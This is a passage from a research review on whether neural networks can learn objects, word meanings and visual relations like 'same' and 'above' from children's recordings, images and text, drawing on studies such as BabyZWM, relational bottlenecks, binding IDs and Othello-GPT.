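The network learns without being given any object outlines. The method relies on common motion, as the four-month-olds did in Kellman and Spelke's rod experiment, but the network can then apply what it learned to a scene in which nothing moves.

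The program can also use the same network to estimate depth by treating the views from two eyes as successive frames, since nearer things shift further between them. BabyZWM, the version trained on 868 hours of BabyView, chose the more distant of two points more than 90% of the time. On a test of outlining distinct objects of any kind, it did about as well as several networks trained on outlines drawn by people, though slightly worse than SAM2, a leading segmentation model.

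Aw and colleagues then trained a version on 132 hours of video from one child, aged 9 to 30 months. It performed similarly on most tasks. So did versions trained on a single pass through this child's video, in order of age, with clips shuffled over no more than a day. This is impressive because a child has to learn from events roughly in the order they happen, while ordinary training shuffles all the data.

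Another test shows a hand acting on one or two objects. It checks whether a network predicts that an object moves as a whole, that something moves along with what supports it, and that a push passes from one object to another. BabyZWM came close to 100% in almost every category, while V-JEPA 2 trained on the same recordings did not. Some of these cases involve relations, but the test is quite lenient. The network is given the hand's final position, and a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame was. A network can pass by moving a cup along with the saucer under it, without having a general representation of "on".

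### How much of the object is in the program?

BabyZWM's success with objects depends on both how it was trained and how its answers are read out. When Aw and colleagues replaced nudging with a standard comparison of patch features, BabyZWM's representation did worse than DINOv3 at outlining objects. They also trained a second network with the same amount of visible information, but spread evenly over the two frames. The two networks performed similarly under the standard comparison, but the second did much worse when the program nudged its patches. The uneven split in BabyZWM's training, though a small change, had made motion available in a few patches that the program could control.

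This is better evidence of use than an ordinary probe provides, because the network itself predicts that the whole mug will move together. But people wrote the program that queries the network and determines which responses count as an object. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built similar programs into the brain. They call this a form of "architectural nativism", in which the procedures are innate and the content is learned.

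A defender of core knowledge could reply that an innate procedure for finding things that move together is already most of an innate concept of an object. This is partly right, because the program supplies the standard for being an object, and it is close to the one Spelke attributes to infants. But the network had to learn from the video which parts of a kitchen meet that standard. If infants work this way, the disagreement over whether they have an innate concept of an object is partly about whether a procedure counts as a concept.

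The concept the program extracts is also limited. It finds bounded things that move as wholes, which is only part of what it takes to represent an entity. With two frames less than half a second apart, the network can't follow a mug that stays behind a cereal box for several seconds, and Aw and colleagues say they did not test object permanence. Their main tests don't cover sensitivity to mass either. The network also has no names or kinds, and these tests don't require it to recognise today's mug as the one it saw yesterday.

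### When speech and sight don't match

BabyView also contains about 673 hours of speech. Lin and colleagues used it to set a public challenge, EgoBabyVLM, to learn the meanings of words and sentences from these recordings alone. They first measured how well the words match the pictures. They used a version of CLIP to score the similarity between each utterance and the frame it accompanies, then shuffled the utterances and scored them again. They compared the two sets of scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

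They then trained the same kinds of model on BabyView and three other collections, with roughly similar numbers of frames and utterances. The test gives a choice of two answers and draws its vocabulary from the words in each model's own training data. These are the results for the contrastive model, which learns in much the same way as the one trained on S:

| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Single words | Sentences |
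|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.4% | 53.8% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.2% | 51.5% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 60.6% | 51.6% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 68.8% | 64.1% |

Chance is 50%. A generative model trained on BabyView scored 51.2% on single words and 49.7% on sentences.

These figures can't be compared directly with the 61.6% that Vong and colleagues reported, because the tests are very different. One way to compare them is to rescale each score so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%. On that scale, the network trained on S scored 49% with frames from S's video and 13% with objects on a white background. The BabyView model scored 7% on single words, with unfamiliar pictures and a vocabulary that included rare words. So both studies found that little of what a network learns about words from a child's recordings carries over to new pictures.

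Lin and colleagues conclude that the poor match between speech and sight is the cause. To test this, they gave increasing proportions of the photographs the wrong captions. The contrastive model's overall score fell from 66.5% with correct captions to 61.2% with three-quarters of them reassigned, and to 48.8% with all of them reassigned. Mismatched captions can therefore prevent learning, but the model still learned surprisingly well with three-quarters of them reassigned, scoring higher than it did on BabyView. Either the speech in BabyView matches the pictures even less often than those captions did, or something else about the recordings makes learning harder, such as blurred pictures, short utterances or too few examples of each thing.

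### Learning words without their meanings

A learner can get quite far with language from how words are used with other words, without connecting them to anything visible. Lin and colleagues also trained a language model only on the transcripts from BabyView. It scored 71.8% on tests of word meaning in which chance was 50%, including one about the visual properties of things. When it was also trained with pictures, it scored slightly lower, at 71.0%.

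BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, tests what language models can learn from an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. Joshua Tenenbaum thinks it has shown that grammar can be learned from limited data, but that current architectures struggle with common sense, physical reasoning and social relations, according to *En gelişmiş yapay zekâlar bile öğrenmede bir bebeğin gerisinde kalıyor*, in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. This is one researcher's opinion, reported second-hand, but it fits the BabyView results.

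The First 1,000 Days project at Princeton addressed the shortage of recordings by putting cameras and microphones in 15 homes and recording for 12 to 14 hours a day. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of eight of the children, each with 1,900 to 6,600 hours of audio and 6 to 27 million words. They trained a separate network on the speech around each child, day by day. One part of each network divides the sound into 20-millisecond units, and another predicts the next unit.

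On average, the networks learned to distinguish 37.5 of the 39 sounds of English. They also learned most of the 649 words on a standard checklist that parents fill in. The networks and the children reached the same stages of vocabulary growth an average of 22 days apart.

But a network counts here as having learned a word if it confidently predicts the word's sequence of sounds on at least 15 occasions. It has no visual input, so it could learn "mug" in this sense without any information about what a mug is. The checklist, by contrast, records which words a child understands.

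The close match in timing is also partly built in. Raviv and colleagues adjusted three settings for each child using that child's vocabulary. For example, they set the rate of weight updates so that the network would complete about 100,000 by the age at which the child understood 50 words. The match therefore shows that one design can be fitted to eight children, but not that it could have predicted when each would learn. The researchers also replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech, which made the problem considerably easier.

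Their finding about quantity bears more directly on the head-camera studies. The network learned none of the 649 words by 24 months when trained on a tenth of one child's daily speech, slightly less than an hour a day. It learned 80 words with 30% of the speech, and with 70% it learned about nine-tenths as many as with all of it. SAYCam has only an hour or two a week. However, fewer hours of speech here also mean fewer weight updates, so the loss may come partly from less training. Repetition also mattered, since one pass through each day's speech was not enough and the network needed about 25 to 30 daily passes over new and replayed speech.

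### Why do the networks fall short?

The networks trained on children's recordings learned some visual categories and learned to represent bounded objects. Researchers identified the categories mostly by using labelled examples, and the objects by slightly moving patches of an image. The networks also matched names to some familiar things but had difficulty with new examples. None of these studies tested a general relation such as "on" or "same", or whether a network can track an individual object over minutes or days.

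Too little data could explain much of the trouble with names. The network trained on S received 37,500 utterances. Even at ten words each, that is 375,000 words, a sixteenth of what the least-recorded child in the Princeton study heard. Because speech so rarely describes what the child is seeing, a learner needs many more examples than it would with captions. Lin and colleagues showed that a learner gets more from captioned photographs than from the same amount of BabyView, but this doesn't show how much it would learn from ten or a hundred times as much BabyView.

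Lin and colleagues suspect that current models also lack information that children have. A parent often looks or points at the thing she is naming, which can help a child pick it out among many. People also talk about things that have just disappeared or are about to arrive, while these models pair words only with what is visible as they are spoken. And a child who hears "push" while pushing a mug has information about the word that no frame contains. These suggestions are plausible, but the experiments don't test them, because no model in the challenge received the same recordings with gaze or action added. Some of the missing information may already be in the video. It shows pointing hands, and a model with a longer memory could connect "ball" with the ball that rolls into view three seconds later.

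The case for missing priors is strongest if a child's recordings contain too little information for any general learner. For bounded objects, the BabyZWM results are evidence that the recordings contain enough. BabyZWM succeeded with the same recordings on which V-JEPA 2 had failed. It needed only a different division of the visible patches and a different readout, not more data, touch or conversation. The earlier model had lacked a good enough way of learning from motion. It is not yet known whether a better learning method would also be enough for names, because no learner has acquired a broad vocabulary from these recordings that it can apply to new pictures.

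## Can visual relations such as "same" and "above" be learned without being built in?

A network that has separated a mug from a book still has to represent how the two are related. This is harder than finding objects, because a relation has no appearance of its own. Two identical mugs don't look like two identical spoons, but anyone who understands "same" can apply it to both pairs, and to things they have never seen. "Above", like "on", also depends on which thing has which role.

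### Memorising pairs or comparing them

Suppose a learner sees two items at a time and has to answer "same" or "different". If its training pictures show only one type each of mug, bowl and spoon, there are nine ordered pairs, three of them "same". One learner could memorise the answer for each pair. Another could measure the height and width of both items, subtract one set of measurements from the other, and answer "same" if both differences are zero. Then a kettle appears:

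| Pair (height and width in cm) | Differences | Memoriser | Comparer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug (10, 8) and mug (10, 8) | 0, 0 | same | same |
| Mug (10, 8) and bowl (7, 15) | 3, −7 | different | different |
| Kettle (22, 18) and kettle (22, 18) | 0, 0 | no stored answer | same |
| Kettle (22, 18) and mug (10, 8) | 12, 10 | no stored answer | different |

Both learners get every training pair right, so researchers have to test a network on new things to find out which learner it resembles. The network's inductive bias determines which one it will be.

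Subtraction can also represent "above". If the mug is at a height of 90 cm and the book is at 75 cm, the mug's height minus the book's is 15 cm and the reverse is −15 cm, so the sign shows which is higher. A learner that kept only the size of the difference could still judge "same", but it could not tell which object was above the other.

### Why convolutional networks struggled with "same"

Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, first trained nine convolutional networks of different sizes on labelled examples of 23 visual puzzles made of simple closed curves, and kept the best result for each puzzle. The networks did worse on puzzles about whether shapes were the same than on puzzles about where shapes were. In one puzzle, the task was to tell whether two shapes were mirror images across the line midway between them. People in an earlier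 study learned this rule from about six examples on average, but the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples.

The puzzles also differed in how they looked, so Ricci and colleagues designed a second experiment that used the same images for both kinds of relation. Each image contained small black-and-white patterns, usually two, on a blank background. One set of labels recorded whether two patterns were identical, and the other whether the patterns were arranged more horizontally or more vertically. The network learned the arrangement quickly in every run but often failed to learn "same". When the images were more than 60 pixels wide, more than half of the runs on "same" stayed at chance throughout training on 20 million images.

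The network can't have been memorising pairs of patterns, although Ricci and colleagues describe this as rote memorisation. Learning was little affected when the patterns were enlarged from 3 by 3 pixels to 7 by 7, which raises the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 560 trillion. Enlarging the whole image did make learning harder. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the network learned "subtraction templates", filters that compare whatever is in one place with whatever is in another. A template works for any pattern, but the network needs a separate one for each relative position of the two places. An image 180 pixels wide allows about ten times as many relative positions as one 60 pixels wide. If this explanation is right, the network's comparison generalised across patterns but not across relative positions.

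The network's success with arrangements is also weaker evidence that it learned "above" than it seems. The label is "vertical" whichever pattern is on top, so the network doesn't need to represent which pattern is above and which is below. It could just detect whether the marks in the image form a tall group or a wide one.

People don't find "same" an especially hard concept. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) points out that human results on the 23 puzzles show no clear difference between the two groups, so the difficulty seems particular to convolutional networks. *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) notes that some later convolutional networks learned to classify abstract shapes as same or different. But Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers found in 2022 that accuracy fell sharply when the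 shapes were very unlike those in training, even in networks that had first learned to classify photographs.

### What pretraining adds

The networks that Ricci and colleagues tested had to learn to see and compare at the same time, using only simple drawings and patterns. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) compared different kinds of earlier training. They used four kinds of object: squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of real things. For each kind, they trained networks on 6,400 labelled images and tested them on new objects of all four kinds.

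Networks that started from random weights stayed at chance on squiggles, as in the earlier work. But a vision transformer that had first learned to match images with captions, using the CLIP method, averaged 97.8% on the three other kinds of object after training on squiggles. It also got 80–90% right on realistic scenes in which two copies of an object could differ in angle and lighting, so it wasn't just checking whether pixels matched.

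The choice of labelled examples mattered a great deal. When the same pretrained network learned the task from photographs of real objects instead, it scored 50.0% on squiggles, which is chance. Colour and texture are usually enough to tell two real objects apart, so the network could mostly learn the task without comparing shapes, but squiggles differ only in shape. This counts against the idea that natural images alone will teach "same", because the more natural examples led to a narrower concept here.

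Even the best network didn't fully learn the relation that the labels defined. Its accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 97.7% to 51.6% when one object in each "different" pair was a mirror image of the other, because it called nearly all of the pairs "same". Tartaglini and colleagues suspect that pretraining had already taught the network to ignore reflection, since researchers commonly flip images at random during training. Ignoring reflection would be sensible for mugs, because a mug seen from the other side is still the same mug, but it is a mistake for the letters b and d, which are mirror images of each other.

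The network was trained on 6,400 labelled examples of the exact question in the test, after pretraining on 400 million captioned images. Some of those captions may have provided further supervision by including phrases like "two of". Research cited by Tartaglini and colleagues found that infants under a year old need fewer than ten examples to generalise "same" and "different".

### Two stages inside a vision transformer

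High accuracy doesn't show how a network reaches its answers, so Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, examined the internal workings of vision transformers trained on two tasks. The simpler task was to determine whether two objects matched in both colour and shape. The harder one was to determine whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation. For example, a pair of red circles and a pair of blue stars show the same relation, because the objects within each pair match. Children younger than six find this kind of task difficult.

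In roughly the first half of the CLIP network's layers, the patches of an object mostly exchanged information with each other. In later layers, they increasingly drew on patches elsewhere, including those of the object being compared with theirs. In the harder task, attention within each pair peaked before attention between the pairs. The architecture doesn't require this order, which is probably the one a person would follow to work out the answer.

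Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the network used what it had computed. In the early layers, they could replace an object's colour without disturbing its shape, and the network's answer changed accordingly. For the harder task, they trained a linear probe to read the network's representation of whether each pair matched. When they added the probe's direction for "different" to a middle layer's activity for a matching pair, the network reliably treated the pair as one that didn't match. In later layers, this edit mostly stopped working even though the probe was still accurate, so information can remain easy to decode where the network no longer depends on it.

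They also gave the network invented colours and shapes, by inserting new lists of numbers where it normally represents these properties. The comparison worked well when each list was the sum of two familiar ones and fairly well when it was a blend, but it failed when the numbers were random. The network had therefore learned a comparison that extends beyond the objects in its training, but not to arbitrary colours and shapes.

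These results came mainly from CLIP, but Lepori and colleagues also trained networks with other kinds of pretraining on the same tasks:

| Pretraining | Images | Two objects | Two pairs | Realistic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (captions) | 400 million | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 (images alone) | 142 million | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| Category labels | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
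| DINO (images alone) | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| Masked autoencoder (images alone) | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | – | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

The last column shows how well a network trained on the simpler task did on realistic scenes without further training. Chance is 50% throughout.

Pretraining on unlabelled images helps. The masked autoencoder did better on the harder task than the network pretrained with category labels, which had seen about eleven times as many images. But after pretraining, every network in the table learned the relation from 6,400 labelled images. The results show that self-supervised learning produces features that make "same" easy to learn from labels, but not that it learns the relation without them.

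The last column also shows that an internal mechanism isn't proof of a general concept. DINOv2 showed the two stages even on the realistic scenes, but its answers there were no better than guesses. It isn't clear why only CLIP succeeded. Training on captions may have helped, but CLIP also trained on by far the most images. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining, more than its objective, produces the two stages.

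### Changing how the network learns

A learner's bias can also come from its training procedure. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, returned to small convolutional networks like those that had failed in 2018. They used ten sets of labelled images, each with a different kind of shape, such as arrows or irregular polygons. Ordinary training looks for a single set of weights φ that minimises the total loss over all the sets:

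Σₜ Lₜ(φ).

With this method, the networks mostly stayed near 50%, even on new examples of familiar kinds of shape. Gupta and colleagues then used the same images for meta-learning, which looks for starting weights θ that make each set easy to learn:

Σₜ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)).

The expression in brackets is the network's weights after one small learning step of size α on set t. The loss therefore depends on how well the network does after training on a handful of examples, rather than before. Starting weights that encoded only facts about arrows would be little use for polygons, so the procedure favours starting weights that help with all the sets.

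The largest of these networks, with six convolutional layers, became almost perfect on familiar kinds of shape. When Gupta and colleagues left one kind out of training and tested the network on it, accuracy was about 95% for seven of the ten kinds. So the architecture was not the obstacle in these experiments, and the network needed no special part for relations.

This is strong evidence that "same" doesn't have to be built in, but it doesn't show that unstructured data would be enough. The labels indicated whether each pair matched, and the researchers had sorted the images into sets that differed in their shapes but shared the relation. That arrangement supplied much of the information the network needed to learn "same". A child's surroundings don't come sorted like this, although people sometimes show children several matching pairs in a row.

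### The relational bottleneck

Another approach is to build a comparison into the network. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, define a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations between items pass from perception to later stages. If the items are x₁ to x_N, the later stages receive only

R = {r(xᵢ, xⱼ)} for every pair with i ≠ j,

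where r is a function that compares two items. In practice, an encoder usually turns each item into a list of numbers, and the program multiplies the corresponding numbers in two lists and adds up the results. This inner product is large when the lists are similar.

Suppose the items are a mug, a bowl and a second, identical mug. If matching items score 1 and different ones score 0, the comparisons are 0 for the first two, 1 for the first and third, and 0 for the last two. A spoon, a fork and a second, identical spoon give the same three numbers. The later stages can't learn a rule that works only for mugs, because they have no information about mugs.

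In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) used a version of this idea with two separate streams. One stream encodes each image. The other, a recurrent network called the controller, writes a tag to memory alongside each encoded image but never receives the encoded images themselves. When a new image arrives, the program compares it with the stored images and gives the controller the tags of those that match, along with a measure of how close the match is. The controller can thus detect that the first item has appeared again without any information about what it looks like.

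They trained this network on labelled pairs made from as few as two of 100 characters and tested it on the other 98. Two characters give only four ordered pairs, which would be easy to memorise, but the network got at least 95% of the new pairs right. The other networks they tested, including a transformer, sometimes generalised when trained on more characters, but none succeeded in the hardest condition. Webb, Frankland and colleagues report that comparable networks with a memory but no bottleneck need roughly ten times as much training data to learn relational tasks.

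An ordinary inner product gives the same result in either order, so it can't distinguish "the mug is above the book" from "the book is above the mug". The Abstractor, another network that Webb, Frankland and colleagues describe, solves this by encoding the two roles differently. For example, if h is an item's height from the floor, one encoder could produce (h, 1) and the other (1, −h). The inner product for items A and B is then

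h_A × 1 + 1 × (−h_B) = h_A − h_B,

which is 15 for the mug and the book and −15 for the book and the mug. Nobody has to tell the network to use height, because training adjusts both encoders.

### Has the answer been designed in?

The objection is largely right for "same". An inner product measures similarity, so the network only has to learn how to encode the items and how similar two items must be to count as the same. In the 2020 experiments, the network also received each character as a separate image, so it didn't have to find the objects. All the networks in that study used a normalisation step that rescales each item relative to the others in the same problem, and they generalised much less well without it.

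The objection is weaker for "above". The designer supplies a comparison between two roles, but the network has to learn which property to compare, and it could use the same machinery to learn "larger than" or "darker than". By this report's definitions, the bottleneck is built-in machinery rather than built-in content because it contains no beliefs about particular things, although it does build in the assumption that what matters is how things compare.

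That assumption can be wrong. A network that receives only comparisons can't use the fact that one of the items is a knife. Tartaglini and colleagues say that the design that gives such architectures their advantage also makes them worse at other visual tasks. Webb and colleagues accept that human reasoning isn't purely relational and suggest a bottleneck that lets some information about the items through.

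The bottleneck may help with more than learning relations. *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the bottleneck led a network to represent different dimensions of its input separately, using relatively little data. Unlabelled pictures alone could not guarantee this separation for size and hue. The network could go further because its task and architecture supplied extra constraints.

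Experiments by Lepori and colleagues roughly compare building structure in with learning it from unlabelled images. They took a transformer with random weights, which was at chance on the task with two pairs, and added two terms to its loss. One encouraged it to represent colour and shape in separate parts of the representation, and the other encouraged attention to move first within objects and then between them. With both terms, accuracy rose to 94.1%, but only to 77.4% on combinations of colour and shape that were not in training. DINOv2, which was pretrained on a great many unlabelled images without these terms, scored 94.7% on those combinations. Pretraining therefore generalised better than the built-in structure, at least for simple coloured shapes.

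### Relations without labels for relations

Animals can learn some relations without being trained on the right answers. Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik reported in 2016 that newly hatched ducklings that had imprinted on a pair of matching objects would then follow other matching pairs. Evolution probably supplied much of this ability, since the ducklings had so little experience. But the experiment suggests a fairer way to test self-supervised networks, by checking whether they treat pictures that share a relation as similar without first being trained to name the relation.

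Guy Davidson, Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake tested neural networks on spatial relations in *Spatial relation categorization in infants and deep neural networks* (2024), using tasks from research on infants. Some of the networks had learned only from one baby's head-camera video, and none had been trained on relations. They reproduced many of the patterns found in infants for "above", "below" and "between", but had difficulty matching the findings on containment. This is the most direct evidence here that some spatial relations can emerge from ordinary visual learning. However, the tasks tested how the networks group pictures, not whether they use "above" to predict or infer anything.

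Vision-language models, which learn from both pictures and text, can answer questions about relations directly. In 2022 Tristan Thrush and colleagues introduced Winoground, which tests whether a model can match two pictures to two captions that contain the same words in different orders. No model they tested did much better than chance, but that is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that relations can be learned from images alone, because the captions in the training data already describe many relations.

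A robot or a game-playing program could also learn relations from the consequences of its actions. Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, trained a program to learn what "left of" means in three Atari games. In one game, being left of a ladder matters only if the player is on the same platform. In another, a skier has to steer well before reaching a flag, so the learned region for "left" extends diagonally up the slope. The program adapted the relation to each game, but it started with a lot of help, including a list of the objects and their positions, logical rules that already contained the relation, and a language model's general description of "left". Shindo and colleagues added the description because relations trained for reward alone often don't match the intended concept, or people can't interpret them at all.

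## What do models trained on text and other symbol sequences show?

Text, like image captions, contains relations because people put them there. Someone who writes "the mug is on the table" has already divided the scene into objects and a relation between them. The word "mug" is the same string whether the mug is blue, chipped or half hidden by a cereal box, so a language model never has to learn that these are things of one kind. If such a model has human concepts, it may have learned from text a division of the world that it could not have found on its own.

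The usual reply is that the model still has to extract the structure. It receives text as a sequence of arbitrary code numbers. If "mug" is number 9,214 and "cup" is number 387, the numbers don't indicate that the words have similar meanings. Nor does the number for "on" indicate that the word relates two things in a particular order. The model can learn these facts only from which numbers tend to occur near which others.

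The objection is strongest for kinds and for relations that have names. A model that learns where people say "mug" and where they say "bowl" has learned a human convention. Children also pick up many concepts from speech, such as "weed" and "uncle", so a learner can copy a concept and still have it. But copying makes the model's success poor evidence about what a learner could find in raw video.

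The objection is weaker for keeping track of the things in a particular passage. Grammar shows which city goes with which person, but the model has to learn the grammar and then keep the pairs apart, even if those names and cities have never occurred together before. It can't learn how to do that from vocabulary alone.

### Keeping two people apart

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, examined how models track which attribute belongs to which entity. In one of their passages, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city Bob lives in. A model that registered only which names and countries had appeared couldn't choose between Paris and Bangkok. This is the same binding problem as in the earlier example of fruits and colours.

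Feng and Steinhardt found that the model adds a marker, which they call a binding ID, to its activity for each person and each country. If f(x) is the part of the activity that encodes the word itself, then

Alice: f(Alice) + p₀  France: f(France) + c₀
Bob: f(Bob) + p₁  Thailand: f(Thailand) + c₁.

The marker p₀ is paired with c₀, and p₁ with c₁. To answer the question, the model finds the country whose marker is paired with Bob's and names its capital.

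To test whether the model uses the markers, the researchers estimated the difference c₁ − c₀ by averaging over 500 samples. They added it to the activity for the first country and subtracted it from the activity for the second, which swaps the markers but leaves the countries alone. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, because the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's markers had the same effect. Swapping both sets restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference.

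The markers are also fairly general. In passages with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the usual markers with ones from a task about coloured shapes, and the model still answered correctly 71% of the time, compared with 88% with its usual markers and 33% by chance. With markers from a task with short biographies, accuracy was only 47%. Every sufficiently large model they tested from two families used binding IDs, but in one question-answering task a model used a different method.

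Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", with up to 20 groups. The models used three methods to find an answer: they relied on the group's place in the list, used the word in the question to find its partner, or followed a direct pointer to the answer. The accepted view had been that models use the group's place. In the model described in most detail, this explained behaviour well for the first and last groups but explained only about 20% of it for those in the middle. A simulation that combined all three methods agreed closely with the models' predictions.

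So language models represent which things belong together, but they don't rely on abstract markers alone. Nobody in the passage about Alice and Bob moves house, so the experiment shows that a model can keep entities distinct but doesn't test whether it can track how they change.

### From a subject to its object

Models also learn lasting relations during training, such as which musician plays which instrument. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one simple operation could stand in for the way a model retrieves such facts. If s is the model's activity for the subject, the operation is

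o ≈ Ws + b,

where o is the later activity from which the model produces the object. Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b. The map for "plays the instrument" should take Miles Davis to the trumpet and Carol Jantsch to the tuba.

The researchers estimated each map from eight examples by calculating how small changes in s would change the model's output. Because the map approximates the model's own computation, it is less open than a trained probe to the worry that it has learned the answer itself.

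Hernandez and colleagues tried this on 47 relations, counting only facts that the model already got right. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. Adding one fixed vector to every subject worked less well, so these relations generally need more than the word arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen". For the relation between a company and its chief executive, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time. The model could still name 69 chief executives correctly, so it evidently has this information in a more complicated form. The researchers suggest there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

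To test for use, they ran the map backwards. If o is the activity for "trumpet" and o′ is the activity for "guitar", the required change to the subject is

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o).

Adding Δs to the activity for Miles Davis should make the model output "guitar" as the instrument he plays. For relations with a good linear map, such edits worked about as well as replacing the subject's whole representation with that of someone who plays the guitar. However, the researchers had chosen the layer for each relation partly by where the edits worked best.

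The maps can also recover facts that the model doesn't state. Hernandez and colleagues gave the model prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the sentence again. The model's top prediction was the true answer 2% of the time, while applying the relevant map to its activity for the subject gave the true answer 54% of the time.

These results are good evidence that a model can represent a relation as a reusable operation that works for subjects outside the examples used to estimate it. But they are only weak evidence against the objection about copying, because people had written down both the facts and the phrases "plays the" and "the capital of".

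### Rules over arbitrary words

Some relations depend only on the pattern of the words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two complete examples of a pattern and an unfinished third, such as "mug tree mug, lamp coin lamp, frog door". The pattern here is ABA, so the answer is "frog". Other prompts used the pattern ABB. The words were random, so their meanings were no help, but the model was right 95% of the time. Gary Marcus and colleagues used the same kind of rule to study seven-month-old infants in 1999.

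Yang and colleagues traced the answer to three groups of attention heads:

1. In early layers, some heads compare the words within each example and encode the role of the third word, which is A if it repeats the first word and B if it repeats the second.
2. In middle layers, other heads use the roles in the complete examples to predict which role comes next.
3. In later layers, a third group finds the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

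The researchers tested the first two groups with pairs of prompts that gave the same word different roles. "Mug tree mug" and "tree mug mug" both end in "mug", but the last word has role A in the first and role B in the second. Copying the heads' activity from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer that the other rule would give. For the third group, they kept the rule fixed and swapped the words. Disabling the most important heads in any group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while a control procedure did so only after nearly all the heads were disabled.

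The roles aren't perfectly abstract, because the first two groups also retain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues point out that content affects people's reasoning too. A more serious limitation for the blank-slate question is that the model was trained on an enormous amount of human text, which is full of repeated patterns.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, avoided this by training small networks from scratch on sequences of meaningless tokens. Most networks learned only the ABA and ABB rules, but in one condition they learned ten longer patterns, such as ABABA and ABCBB. Webb was also one of the authors of the earlier study, so this is an extension more than an independent check. They calculated the average difference in activity between two rules that diverge only at the last token of the example,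 and added it at that token. They then counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer:

| Training data | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens, 2 rules | 0% |
| 100 tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| 500 or more tokens, 2 rules | close to 100% |

Li and Webb made these measurements as soon as each network became accurate. Networks trained on few tokens and few rules first solved the task in some other way, and developed an abstract code for the rule only after much more training. A plain network without attention, trained on 10,000 tokens, switched 100% of the time, although it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer to become accurate.

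Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture. That seems right for this task, but they designed the data so that repetition was the only reliable guide to the answer, and what children hear is never so free of distractions. The networks also reproduced only the first of the three groups of heads, and applied the rule to new tokens differently from Llama3-70B. So it remains unclear how the rest of the larger model's mechanism develops.

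### A board from a list of moves

Records of the board game Othello contain no human vocabulary, but the world that produces them is richer. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, and the legal moves depend on the current colours, but a record lists only the squares the players chose.

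*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, describes Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict the next move from such lists. It received no picture of the board and no rules, yet a non-linear probe could accurately read the state of the board from the network's activity. Linear probes did badly, so the non-linear probe may have computed much of the board state itself.

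*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, explains why the first linear probes worked poorly. Those probes were trained to distinguish black discs from white ones, but the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Suppose one number in the network's activity is +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 before Black's moves and −1 before White's, so a single threshold on this number can separate "mine" from "yours" but not black from white. Linear probes worked well once the researchers labeled the discs "mine" and "yours".

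The network also uses this information. When researchers edited its activity to represent a board with a different disc on one square, its predicted moves changed to fit that board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that a simple linear edit is enough to do this. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), editing a single layer has some effect, but editing several layers works better.

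A probe's score can still exaggerate how much the network has worked out. The list of moves itself shows which squares have discs on them and, usually, who put them there. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes measuring a probe against what simple features of the input already predict (the floor) and what the full input could predict (the ceiling):

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

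For example, if the floor were 0.70 and the ceiling 1, a probe that scored 0.97 would recover 90% of the difference. Garg retested Othello-GPT against a baseline that never simulates discs changing colour. The retest supported the claim that the network represents the board, most strongly for "mine" and "yours".

Othello-GPT is therefore a strong example of a network discovering a hidden state from unlabelled sequences. However, it did not have to discover the squares, because each playable square has its own token. A network that learns from video has no such list of places or things. Othello-GPT also did not have to track moving objects, since Othello discs stay where players put them.

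### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

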